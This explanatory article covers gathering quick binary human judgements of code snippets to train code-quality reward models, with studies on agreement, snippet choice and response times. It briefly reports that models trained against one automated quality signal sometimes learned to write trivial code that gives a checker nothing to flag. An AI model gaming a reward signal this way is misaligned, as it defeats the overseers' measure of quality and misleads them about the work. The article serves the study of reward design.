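# Collecting quick good-or-bad judgements of short code snippets as labels for code quality

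## What a code quality label is and how it trains a model

A code quality label is one person's recorded verdict on a piece of code. In the simplest version, a programmer, called a rater, looks at a snippet and judges it good or bad, which gives a binary label. A snippet runs from a few lines to about one screen of code and is shown without the rest of its program. Thousands of these labels can train a reward model, a program that scores code no rater has seen. A second model, which writes code, can then train to raise that score.

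People voted on code snippets before anyone trained models on the votes. Open Hub's *Code Smack Down* page describes an early website where a programmer posted two snippets and the community voted one "Hot" and the other "Not". The votes settled everyday questions, such as which variable name is best or whether a refactoring (a rewrite that doesn't change what the code does) is worth the trouble. After voting, people could see the results and argue in the comments. The aim was for programmers to improve their own code and have some fun. The site collected pairwise preferences, which are choices of the better of two pieces of code for the same task, rather than judgements of single snippets.

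### Why passing tests does not settle the matter

Programmers can check code without asking anyone's opinion by writing tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Tests are easy to repeat, and their results are hard to dispute. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) note in *Themis* that developers who train models to write code have mostly rewarded them for what happens when the code runs. Models now do extremely well by that measure. Kadam (2026) reports in *Beyond Passing Tests* that the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, was 97% at the start of September 2026.

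METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from slightly older models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, hired four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects. Most of the changes had already passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

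That "roughly half" already allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore measured every model against 68% instead of 100%, so a model with a raw approval rate of 34% scores 50%. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four fifths of the way to acceptable, but still rejected almost a third of the 47. A yes-or-no question records a small reservation as a full rejection, which will matter for binary labels too.

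Style explains only part of the gap. Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the reported problem or broke something else, and the tests were too weak to catch them. The models also had one attempt each and no chance to respond to a reviewer, and the newest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. But later models have not closed the gap in every respect. When Kadam compared thirteen current models in 2026, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and secure code, but not more efficient code. On SusVibes, a security benchmark built from real repositories, the best agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

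*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a flaw that even good tests can miss. FrontierCode is a benchmark from the company Cognition for which maintainers write the acceptance criteria. One task asks for a new C++ function, `LOG_WARNING()`, through which a program should print all its warnings. The maintainer wants every line of a multi-line warning to go through the function, but Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly to the standard error stream. The user sees the same text either way, so both versions pass a test of the output. A person reading the code can see that if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the file will get only the first line of each warning.

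### What "quality" covers

The international standard, ISO/IEC (2023), divides software product quality into nine characteristics. Several of them, such as compatibility with other products, make little sense for twenty lines of code. Kadam keeps four for source code: correctness, readability together with maintainability, efficiency, and security. Paul and colleagues use five, because they count speed and memory use separately. For snippets, it helps to separate readability from maintainability, because they differ in how much a rater can see of each.

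| Attribute | Meaning | What a reader can judge by eye | What takes more than reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | A person's judgement of how easy the code is to understand | Nearly all of it | Little, though readers differ |
| Maintainability | How easily people can change and extend the code later | Naming, structure, repetition, tangled logic | The cost of actually building on the code |
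| Correctness | Whether the code gives the right results | Plain mistakes | Running it on many inputs |
| Efficiency | How much time and memory the code uses | Obviously wasteful steps | Measurement on realistic data |
| Security | Whether an attacker can misuse the code | Well-known dangerous patterns, for a trained eye | Expert analysis of the whole program, or attempted attacks |

Lu and colleagues divide the work in much the same way. They run tests to check behaviour and commands to check that the project still builds. A language model with written instructions reads the code to judge its conventions, design and readability.

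Maintainability is harder to judge than naming. A reader can see bad names, but can only predict whether code will be hard to extend. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tests this directly. It splits a programming task into two parts, the second of which depends on the first. Either a human or an AI agent writes the first part, and the same agent writes the second in both cases. The results suggest that agent code creates problems that build up as others reuse it, and that current benchmarks and metrics miss them.

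Efficiency and security are harder still to judge by reading the code. Paul and colleagues point out that even measured run times are noisy unless the code runs in a tightly controlled environment, and that automated security checkers match surface patterns and miss weaknesses that depend on the surrounding program. A rater who sees only a snippet also lacks that context.

Labels also depend on taste. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) defines four preferences, including commenting and readability, on which programmers can choose differently without making the code less correct. The choice depends on experience, the project and industry customs. Two competent raters can therefore disagree about a snippet without either making a mistake.

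Kadam refuses to combine the dimensions of code quality into one score. A rater who gives a good-or-bad vote combines them mentally, using weights that nobody records.

### One function, four labels

Here is an invented Python function that looks up users in a database by their id numbers.

```python
def get_users(db, ids):
    r = []
    for i in ids:
        u = db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + str(i)).fetchone()
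        if u != None:
            r.append(u)
    return r
```

Given ordinary id numbers, it works. It also has a security hole, because it pastes each id straight into the database query. Anyone who can supply the text `0 OR 1=1` as an id gets back a user they had no business seeing. A pairwise preference needs a second version to compare it with:

```python
def get_users(db, ids):
    users = []
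    for user_id in ids:
        row = db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,)).fetchone()
        if row is not None:
            users.append(row)
    return users
```

One rater who notices the hole might label the first function in any of these ways:

- Binary label: bad.
- Rating from 1 to 5: 2.
- Pairwise preference: the second version is better.
- Written critique: "Pass the id as a parameter. As it stands, a crafted id can change the query. One query per id will also be slow for long lists, and `r` and `u` should have real names."

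Of the four labels, only the critique gives enough information to repair the function, but it is also the slowest to produce and the hardest to turn into a number. The rating shows that the function is poor but not hopeless, provided that different raters mean the same thing by a 2. The binary label takes a second to give, but it leaves out why the function is bad and how bad it is. A rater who missed the hole and likes short functions could have voted "good" just as quickly.

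The pairwise preference has the advantage of not requiring a decision about where "good" begins, but it can miss faults that both versions share. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* stresses that the preferred answer is often only better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong. Here, both versions send a separate query for every id, and the preference doesn't record that fault.

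Comparisons are still the usual training data for reward models. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, though in some well-known early work the developers discarded the strength and trained only on which answer was preferred. Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a task with a lower-rated one. Good-or-bad judgements of a single answer are most familiar from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply. Lambert lists them among the less explored alternatives, though methods for training on them exist. Binary labels are easy to give, but finding out which format produces the better model requires testing.

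### From labels to a trained model

Suppose a project collects 9,000 votes, nine on each of 1,000 Python snippets. It could then use them to improve a code-writing model in roughly the following steps.

1. The team reduces the nine votes on each snippet to one label, or to a share such as seven "good" out of nine.
2. It takes an existing language model, which has already trained on a great deal of code, and alters it so that it reads a snippet and returns a single number instead of more text.
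3. It runs the labelled snippets through this model. Whenever a "good" snippet gets a low number or a "bad" one gets a high number, the training procedure shifts the model's internal settings slightly to reduce the error (the exact measure of error, the training loss, comes in several versions). After enough of this, the team has a reward model.
4. It checks the reward model on labelled snippets that it kept out of the training.
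5. It gives programming tasks to a second model, the one that writes code, and has it produce several solutions to each. The reward model scores them all.
6. The training procedure adjusts the code-writing model so that solutions like the high-scoring ones become more likely and solutions like the low-scoring ones less so. Steps 5 and 6 then repeat over a large number of tasks, with no rater involved.

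The reward model is needed because step 5 requires far more verdicts than people could give. It can also score snippets that would not run. Tests work only on code that can run by itself, and Paul and colleagues observe that code without outside dependencies is very rare in practice. A team can instead skip step 6 and use the scores to pick the best of several solutions whenever a user asks for code.

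Nine thousand votes is a small collection by current standards. Paul and colleagues assembled more than 350,000 pairs of code samples, drawing on changes that real projects had accepted, to train reward models on their five attributes. They had examined dozens of existing reward models and found them weak at scoring anything beyond correctness. As in step 4, they check a reward model by counting how often it gives the higher score to the preferred sample in a pair.

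Two things can go wrong in steps 5 and 6 even if every rater was careful. The first is drift, in which labels on last year's code may fit this year's model badly because different models write in different ways. Lambert therefore recommends collecting labels on output from the model in training or a close relative. The second is that the code-writing model is trained to raise the score, which only approximates quality. In the studies that Kadam reviewed, training against a single automated quality signal sometimes produced models that write trivial code, which leaves a checker nothing to flag.

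A rater who sees only a snippet usually does not know what task its author had in mind. Such votes therefore give a reward model no evidence about whether code does what somebody asked for, so a sensible team would keep running tests alongside the model where possible.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

A reward model can't learn code quality from raters who vote more or less at random. One way to check their reliability is to have two raters label the same snippets and count how often they agree. This raw agreement overstates their reliability when most snippets are good, because two people who nearly always say "good" will nearly always agree, whether or not they read the code. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

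Take two raters who each call 80% of snippets good and who agree on 74% of them. That sounds respectable. But if each had voted blindly at the same rates, both would have said "good" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of snippets and both "bad" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68% agreement by luck. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06 / 0.32 ≈ 0.19

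A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The same 74% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.48 if each rater had called half the snippets good, so a kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how often the raters say "good".

The counts show how weak 0.19 is. On the invented project's 1,000 snippets, these two raters would both say "good" 670 times, both say "bad" 70 times, and disagree on the other 260. Each would call 200 snippets bad, but only 70 of those would be the same snippets.

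## Choosing the snippets and wording the question

How often two raters agree depends partly on what they see and what the team asks them. Before anyone votes, the team has to decide where the snippets come from, how long they are, how much surrounding code to include, how to format them, what to ask, and whether raters may skip. Changing any of these later usually means collecting the votes again.

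### Where the snippets come from

Researchers who study how people understand code often write their own snippets. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich et al., 2022) reviewed 95 experiments. Researchers wrote the snippets in 38 of these, took code from open-source projects in 22, and used private code from industry in only three. Writing the snippets gives more control. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of how people read code with AI help, used six Java snippets of about 30 to 70 lines, written for the study so that differences in mental effort would come from the experiment and not from oddities in the code.

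A reward model will score whatever the code-writing model produces, so it has to learn about the oddities in that output. Lambert's advice to collect labels on the code-writing model's own output therefore applies to snippets too. Some human-written code is also worth including, since otherwise the reward model is trained only on one model's mistakes.

Existing collections are too small and too narrow to replace new votes. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, gathered the five public sets of human readability ratings they could find, which hold 1,083 samples in total. Four of the sets contain only Java, and just 120 samples are in Python.

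A team also needs a rule for picking snippets from its source. In *Improving Code Readability Models with Textual Features*, Scalabrino, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues had 13,044 Java methods (functions that belong to a class) but could get ratings for only 200. They measured every method on features such as line length and the wording of comments, then used an algorithm to pick a set that covered the range of these features. A random sample would have included more methods that closely resembled each other.

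### How long the snippets are and how much they leave out

The best-known collection comes from *Learning a Metric for Code Readability* (Buse and Weimer, 2008), in which 120 computer science students rated 100 short Java snippets averaging 7.7 lines. A program cut the snippets out of open-source projects. Each contained exactly three consecutive simple statements, such as assignments, function calls or returns, plus any comments, blank lines, function headers, and `if` or `for` lines before or between them. No snippet could span two methods, or start inside a block of code and end outside it.

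Buse and Weimer wanted to know which visible features make code readable. In a long sample, too many features interact to separate their effects, but with fewer than three statements there was sometimes too little to judge. The limits on where a snippet could start and end kept it coherent, and the three-statement minimum ruled out trivial snippets containing only imports or comments. Buse and Weimer deliberately removed the context because they were studying low-level details, not trying to imitate how people read whole programs.

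Every student saw the same snippets in the same order and rated each from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. Nobody hurried them, and the extra money went to the first fifty students to start the survey, not to those who finished quickly. The fixed order is a weakness. A snippet that followed an awful one may have looked better to all 120 students, and averaging their ratings would not remove that bias. Buse and Weimer found no trend in how widely the ratings varied as the survey went on, which suggests that practice and tiredness mattered little, but that check could not detect this kind of contrast. Shuffling the snippets for each rater avoids the problem with almost no extra work.

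The students gave 12,000 ratings. Cohen's kappa between a student's ratings and the most common rating for each snippet averaged only 0.18, partly because plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement. A version that gives partial credit for near misses came to 0.33. Buse and Weimer preferred Spearman's correlation, which compares only how two sets of ratings rank the snippets. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Between a student and the average of all the students, it was 0.55. Much of that agreement came from averaging. Shape of Code's *Agreement between code readability ratings given by students* (2012) reanalysed the ratings and found that individual pairs of students agreed very little. Binary labels may also show weak agreement, because they record an absolute verdict and no ranking.

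The snippets' average ratings formed two peaks with a dip at 3.14. Buse and Weimer used the dip to divide the snippets into "less readable" and "more readable", and trained ten kinds of classifier (programs that sort items into classes) to predict the class from simple counts, such as characters and names per line. The best classifiers were right on 75 to 80% of snippets. One classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the average rating, compared with 0.55 for the typical student. Each student's ratings include personal taste, while the classifier had learned from an average in which much of that taste cancels out, so its higher correlation does not mean that it understood code better than the students did. A reward model trained on many people's votes has the same advantage.

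Buse and Weimer also ran their classifier on whole functions from 15 Java programs. Functions it classified as less readable were more likely to change in the next release, to have a bug fix in their history, and to trigger warnings from FindBugs, an automatic bug finder. It classified about half of the functions with FindBugs warnings as less readable, and few of those without.

Length may explain some of that link. Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu (2011), in *A Simpler Model of Software Readability*, tried a version of the classifier on another Java project, and it classified every function longer than about 200 lines as less readable. Long functions also have more room for bugs. Even among the original snippets, which ran from 4 to 11 lines, those with more lines tended to get slightly higher ratings, and those with more characters slightly lower ones. A team should therefore record the length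 of every snippet to check whether its reward model has learned much more than length.

Dorn's *A General Software Readability Model* tested much longer code, using 360 samples of about 10, 30 or 50 lines, with 40 of each length in Java, Python and CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips. Dorn picked the lines at random, so a sample could begin or end in the middle of a statement, as code does on screen when a programmer scrolls through a file. The 5,468 participants came from an online programming course and Reddit, and about 1,800 of them had more than a year of industry experience. Each saw up to 20 samples in random order and rated them from 1 to 5. They gave more than 76,000 ratings, or over 200 per sample.

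The average Spearman correlation between a participant's ratings and the mean was 0.51, close to the 0.55 in the earlier study. Longer code doesn't seem to have made people's rankings much less consistent, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of length.

On the new samples, scores from Buse and Weimer's metric had a correlation of only 0.31 with the mean ratings, compared with 0.72 for the metric that Dorn built from the new data. One long Python sample was made up of several short functions with the same neat structure. Two thirds of the people who saw it rated it 4 or 5, but Buse and Weimer's metric gave it 0%, the lowest possible score.

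The metric failed on some short code too. Dorn describes a seven-line CUDA sample of mostly commented-out code. Two thirds of raters gave it a 1 or 2, while the metric gave it 94%, because it counts comments whether or not they explain anything. But when Dorn retrained the metric's features on the new ratings, they came within 5% of Dorn's own metric over the whole collection. Much of the original failure therefore came from training only on short Java snippets. A reward model could fail in the same way if all its labels come from code of one language and one length.

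Complete functions are a reasonable compromise between snippets of three statements and random windows of code. Scalabrino and colleagues used whole methods of 10 to 50 lines, partly because software cannot analyse the structure of a fragment with a missing bracket. A whole function also has a name and an ending, which help a rater work out what it is for. However, the rater still cannot see faults in the rest of the program.

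The evidence is mixed on whether length itself makes code harder to understand. *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (2023) found six pieces of evidence that it does and seven that it does not. The more practical reason to limit snippet length is that a rater who has to scroll can't take in the snippet at a glance.

### Formatting

Buse and Weimer coloured the code as most editors do but left its layout alone, because automatic formatting is less common than colouring. A team collecting labels for a reward model might prefer to run every snippet through the same formatter. Layout affects votes, but a formatter can fix it automatically, so there is little point in paying people to judge it. The reward model would then learn nothing about layout, but that matters only if nobody formats the finished code.

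### Why a mostly good sample wastes votes

Code that a team gathers without much thought may be mostly good. For *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 write Java solutions to short programming puzzles, and 390 programmers judged 120 of them. The majority found 93 readable and 16 unreadable, and the other 11 were too close to call. The researchers had kept only programs that ran and fitted into 50 lines, which may have removed much of the worst code.

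AI-written code also often looks tidier than human code. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) compared readability scores for pairs of AI-written and human-written code. The AI version scored higher in 405 of 500 pairs in one collection and in 328 of 500 in another, drawn from the programming-practice site LeetCode.

At Sergeyuk and colleagues' ratio of 93 good snippets to 16 bad ones, a set of 1,000 would contain only about 147 bad snippets. With nine votes on each snippet, roughly 7,700 of the 9,000 votes would be judgements of good code. The reward model would have to learn about misleading names, tangled logic, copied blocks and every other common fault from those 147 examples. It could also be right on 85% of the snippets by calling them all good.

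Information theory gives a rough measure of the waste. If a label is equally likely to be good or bad, learning it provides one bit of information. If "good" has a probability *p*, the average is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits,

which comes to about 0.6 when *p* is 0.85. By this measure, 1,000 labels from the lopsided sample are worth about 600 from a balanced one.

Researchers who collect ratings can deal with part of the problem afterwards by choosing the cutoff between good and bad. Scalabrino and colleagues set it at 3.6, the mean rating in their collection, while Buse and Weimer set it at 3.14. A snippet with an average rating of 3.4 would therefore be labelled bad in the first study and good in the second. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) instead treated ratings of 1 and 2 as unreadable, 3 as neutral, and 4 and 5 as readable.

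With a binary question, each rater decides while voting how good a snippet must be to count as "good". This level, the rater threshold, varies from one rater to the next. A team can still set a stricter standard later, for example by requiring seven good votes out of nine, but that won't help much if nearly every snippet has eight or nine.

The remedy is to find more bad code before voting starts. It is better to look for code that is already bad than to spoil good code on purpose, because deliberate damage is easy to spot. Wang and Barr spoiled good code to test readability metrics, using 13 kinds of change that included meaningless names, missing comments and branches that never run. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93% of the spoiled Python versions lower than the originals, but its scores for unspoiled code had an average correlation of only 0.54 with human ratings. A reward model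 that learned mainly from spoiled code might likewise recognise deliberate damage well but still judge ordinary code poorly.

### What to ask

Buse and Weimer told their students that readability was each student's own judgement of how easy a block of code is to understand. They gave no further definition because they wanted people's intuitions. They accepted that listing factors to consider might have produced more agreement.

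Sergeyuk and colleagues interviewed 15 developers and drew up a checklist of 12 aspects of readability, including structure, naming and nesting. Raters scored each snippet on all 12 and also said whether it was readable, but they still agreed very little on that overall judgement. A checklist also makes voting much slower, and speed is one of the main reasons to use binary labels.

The wording of the question affects which faults count against a snippet. Three plausible questions could produce different votes on the first `get_users` function shown earlier, which has the security hole.

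| Question | What a rater is likely to think about | Likely vote on `get_users` |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this readable?" | Names, layout and how quickly the purpose becomes clear | Good, since it is easy to follow despite the names `r` and `u` |
| "Would you merge this?" | Bugs, risks, missing tests and the project's conventions | Bad, if the rater notices the hole |
| "Is this good code?" | Whatever that rater cares about most | Either |

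The question "Is this readable?" best suits a quick look. Posnett and colleagues describe readability as a barrier that a programmer perceives before starting to work with the code, so a first impression is close to what the question should measure. But a reward model trained on the answers probably wouldn't score clear code lower for having a security hole.

"Would you merge this?" is closer to the decision that matters in practice, but it only makes sense if there is a project to merge the code into. METR's maintainers were inconsistent about what to accept even though they knew their projects, and a rater who sees only a snippet has to imagine the project. One rater might imagine a weekend script and another a bank's payment system, so they could reasonably vote differently on the same code.

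The question "Is this good code?" covers every kind of fault, but two raters can both vote "bad" for unrelated reasons. A sentence or two of instructions can narrow the question without turning it into a checklist. A team should use the same wording throughout, because votes on different questions are not interchangeable. The public readability collections show how much labels can vary between studies. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores correlated at 0.60 with Sergeyuk and colleagues' votes but only 0.21 with Buse and Weimer's ratings, although the two studies differed in their code and raters as well as their question.

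### Whether raters may skip

Buse and Weimer's students could skip any snippet, but they did so only 15 times in 12,000. Raters giving binary labels may skip more often. The students could choose the middle score, 3, when they had no strong view, whereas a binary question has no middle answer, so some raters would probably skip instead.

A rater might skip a snippet because it uses an unfamiliar library or because its quality is borderline. Forcing an answer from a rater who doesn't know the library produces a guess. But votes on borderline snippets are useful, because a split vote shows that the snippet is close to the line between good and bad. If raters skip these snippets freely, the remaining votes will make the collection look clearer than it is. A sensible rule is to let raters skip only when they can't follow the code.

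### The invented project

The invented project introduced earlier, with nine votes on each of 1,000 snippets, is meant to improve a model that writes Python. After removing duplicates and trivial functions, the team has a pool of 20,000 complete functions, each 8 to 40 lines long. The model wrote 14,000 of them, and the rest come from open-source projects. The team runs them all through the same formatter. Raters see each function with its own comments and nothing else from the program.

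A small trial suggests that about 80% of the pool is good, so a random 1,000 would include only about 200 bad functions. To find more, the team scores the whole pool with a crude automatic readability metric. In the trial, 60% of the functions in the lowest-scoring fifth were bad, compared with 10% of the rest. The team therefore draws 700 snippets from the lowest fifth and 300 from the remainder:

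expected bad snippets = (700 × 0.6) + (300 × 0.1) = 420 + 30 = 450

That leaves about 550 good ones, close to an even split. The drawback is that most of the bad snippets will be bad in ways the crude metric can detect, such as having very long lines, and only about 30 will have faults that it ranked as harmless. The team keeps the metric's score for every snippet so that it can later check whether the reward model has learned anything beyond the metric. The share of good snippets, 55%, is also no longer an estimate of how much of the model's code is good.

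Each rater gets the snippets in a different order and sees the same instruction: "Is this good code? Vote good if you would be content to look after it as it stands. Vote bad if you notice a bug or a security hole." Each snippet needs votes from nine different people, an odd number so that a majority vote can't end in a tie. Raters may skip a snippet they can't follow, and it then goes to someone else.

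## Setting how long raters may look

A team that pays raters by the hour can buy many hurried votes or fewer careful ones. The 9,000 votes in the invented project would take 25 hours at ten seconds each and 300 hours at two minutes each. Hurried votes are wrong more often, so the team needs to know how fast accuracy falls as raters get less time, and whether the extra votes make up for the lost accuracy.

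### Why haste costs accuracy

The usual explanation comes from the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe choices between two answers. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. Evidence for "good" raises the total and evidence for "bad" lowers it, with random noise added at every moment. The person answers "good" when the total reaches +*a* and "bad" when it reaches −*a*, where the distance *a* is called the bound. When the bound is low, noise can push the total to the wrong bound before much evidence has come in, so answers are fast but often wrong.

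The bound is how much evidence a rater wants before voting either way. It is separate from the rater threshold described earlier, which is how good the code must be to get a "good" vote.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the standard formulas. If *v* is the drift, meaning the average push per second towards the right answer, then

share of correct answers = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*av*))

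average decision time = (*a* / *v*) × tanh(*av*)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. For an invented snippet with a drift of 0.2, they give these results:

| Bound | Correct answers | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 3.8 seconds |
| 4 | 83% | 13.3 seconds |
| 6 | 92% | 25.0 seconds |

Each step up costs about ten seconds or more, and the second step gains less accuracy than the first.

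Experiments support the idea that people trade accuracy for speed. In *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory*, researchers asked some people to answer quickly and others to answer accurately. The bound that best fitted their answers was 0.08 for the first group and 0.17 for the second. People also differ in how they make this trade-off when they get no instructions. *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* found a correlation of 0.57 between participants' average response time and their accuracy.

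The model is less reliable in its details. In the memory experiment, the drift changed along with the bound, and *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* reports effects that the model can't explain if instructions to hurry change only the bound. Researchers also mostly apply the model to very fast decisions, as *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* notes, though some have used it for tasks that take several seconds. Code also fits the model poorly because the evidence doesn't arrive steadily. A rater learns nothing from a bug on line 18 until they reach that line. The model explains why a shorter look produces noisier votes, but a team can't use it to work out how many seconds to allow.

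### Labelling ten images a second

*Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (Krishna, Hata and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment near the upper limit of rating speed. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, watched a stream of 100 images at 100 milliseconds each and pressed the space bar when they saw, for example, a dog. The instructions warned that nobody could catch every dog and that the researchers expected mistakes. Workers on such sites usually check even easy items slowly, because they may lose their pay for errors.

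At that speed, the image of the dog has gone by the time the worker presses the key. Krishna and colleagues measured this delay by showing coloured dot patterns to 1,000 workers. It averaged 378 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 92, so three or four more images had usually appeared before the key press. A single press can't show which image the worker was responding to. They therefore assigned each press a probability across the images shown about 400 milliseconds earlier, with the most probability on those nearest that moment.

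The researchers then showed other workers the same images, in a different random order for each worker, so the dog had different neighbours each time. When they combined the presses, nearly every worker's presses raised the dog's probability, but raised each neighbour's only by chance. They labelled every image with a probability above a chosen cutoff as a dog.

The main test used 10,000 images for each of three subjects: dogs, people riding motorcycles and people eating breakfast. In the fast method, five workers spent 100 milliseconds each on an image, or half a second in total. When three workers went at their own pace, they took 1.7 seconds each, or 5.1 seconds in total. Both methods had a precision of 97%, meaning 97% of the images they labelled as showing the subject did show it.

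The fast method found 81% of the real examples (its recall), compared with 96% when workers went at their own pace. Using ten fast workers instead of five raised recall to 96%, still in about a fifth of the time.

Text needed longer displays, but the saving was similar:

| Task | Time per item, own pace | Time per item, fast | Precision, own pace and fast | Recall, own pace and fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
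| Is this tweet positive? | 4.25 s | 0.25 s | 93%, 94% | 97%, 84% |
| Is this word a synonym? | 6.23 s | 0.6 s | 89%, 88% | 94%, 86% |
| Is this article about the topic? | 14.33 s | 2 s | 96%, 95% | 94%, 81% |

Low recall did little harm in these tasks, because someone building a large collection of dog pictures can replace the missed ones with others. Misses do more harm when a team labels code, because the team uses both the good and the bad labels. If raters press a key only for bad code, every bad snippet they miss enters the training data as good.

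Of the images the fast method missed, 72% were unusual examples of their subject. Krishna and colleagues warn that a set of dog images collected this quickly would favour labradors over rare breeds. Hurried raters may likewise catch familiar faults in code and miss unusual ones.

### Why code takes seconds

People recognise a dog without effort, but they have to read code. Workers in the article task had two seconds to judge articles averaging 105 words. Reading them in full would have meant more than 3,000 words a minute, far faster than anybody reads, but the workers could succeed because a word or two often reveals an article's topic. Short names and deep nesting are also easy to spot in code, but many faults depend on how one line relates to another. In the first `get_users` function, a rater can dislike the names `r` and `u` at once, but to find the security hole, the rater has to notice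 that `ids` comes from outside the function and ends up inside the query.

A vote of "good" also means the rater found nothing seriously wrong, and people are slow to confirm that something is absent. When Krishna and colleagues asked workers to press the key for images *without* a dog, recall at 100 milliseconds per image fell from 94% to 31%. They had to allow 500 milliseconds per image to raise it to 90%.

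When raters see each snippet for several seconds, a team no longer needs the model of delayed key presses, because it is obvious which snippet a vote belongs to. Raters can have separate keys for good and bad, so a missed snippet doesn't count as a verdict. It still helps to show snippets in random order and reassure raters about mistakes.

### Predicting careful judgements from quick ones

A team could collect many quick labels and a few careful ones, then train a model to predict what a careful rater would decide. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, using about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. People made rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and judged whether politicians' statements were true. They could search the web when judging the statements.

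Everyone answered with a probability. For the estimates, people gave a first answer within 15 seconds and could revise it during the next 60 seconds and again during a further 180. The political statements had stages of 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers then hid most of the slow answers from several prediction methods and tested how well each method predicted slow answers it hadn't seen.

On the estimates, the best method had a mean squared error of 0.098 when all the slow answers were available for training, compared with 0.138 for always guessing 50%. When only about 3% of the training cases kept their slow answer, the best error was 0.112, which preserved about two thirds of the modest improvement over guessing. For the political statements, the error rose from 0.123 to 0.127, compared with 0.137 for guessing.

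This is weak support for the idea, and Evans and colleagues say that their data probably make a poor test of it. Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. The method that did best on the full data used neither the identity of the person answering nor the content of the question, which suggests that the other methods gained little from using either. The design may also have kept the answers close together, since each person revised an earlier answer instead of starting afresh. People who were confident at first were less likely to change their minds, which is still a useful result for labelling code.

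Extra time may also correct one kind of error more than the other. Bago et al. (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, found that deliberation made people believe false headlines less but did not reduce their belief in true ones. If the same holds for judgements of code, hurried raters will mostly err by passing bad snippets, not by rejecting good ones. But haste doesn't strengthen every bias. *Judging fast and slow* predicted that time pressure would increase the truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable if they have encountered it before, but found that it did not.

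### Response time as a sign of strength

The time a rater takes to vote can be recorded automatically, and it may indicate how good or bad the code seemed, which the binary label leaves out. In the drift-diffusion model, clear cases have a high drift and so reach the bound sooner. With a bound of 4, raters judge a snippet with a drift of 0.6 correctly 99% of the time and one with a drift of 1.0 almost always. Even a hundred votes would hardly separate the two snippets, but their average decision times are 6.6 and 4.0 seconds. This fits the finding in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) that response times add information where preferences are strong.

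*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) measured how much information response times add to choices in a simple visual task. In 31,854 trials, 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds to choose when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is still little but far more than the choice carried.

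Other recent work uses response times to handle raters who disagree. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can't always adapt to a new person's preferences from a few binary choices, and that adding response times solves this problem. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and response times together can recover the average preference of an anonymous group whose members have different preferences, even if each person makes only one choice. Choices alone can't do this because they don't show how strongly each person feels.

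A test of the method used 13,793 real choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the method's estimate of the group's average preference scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 from choices alone. The gain is small because the estimate from choices alone was already close. The proof requires everyone to have the same bound, which is doubtful given how much people differ in caution.

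*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids that assumption by comparing each person's response times only with that person's other times. With simulated times, its reward models needed 61 to 83% of the usual data to perform as well. The method did poorly with real times from MultiPref, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, probably because the raters also had to mark the strength of their preference and justify it, so the recorded times included much more than the choice. Agreement among the four raters who saw each pair was a better sign of preference strength than response time, and using it raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points.

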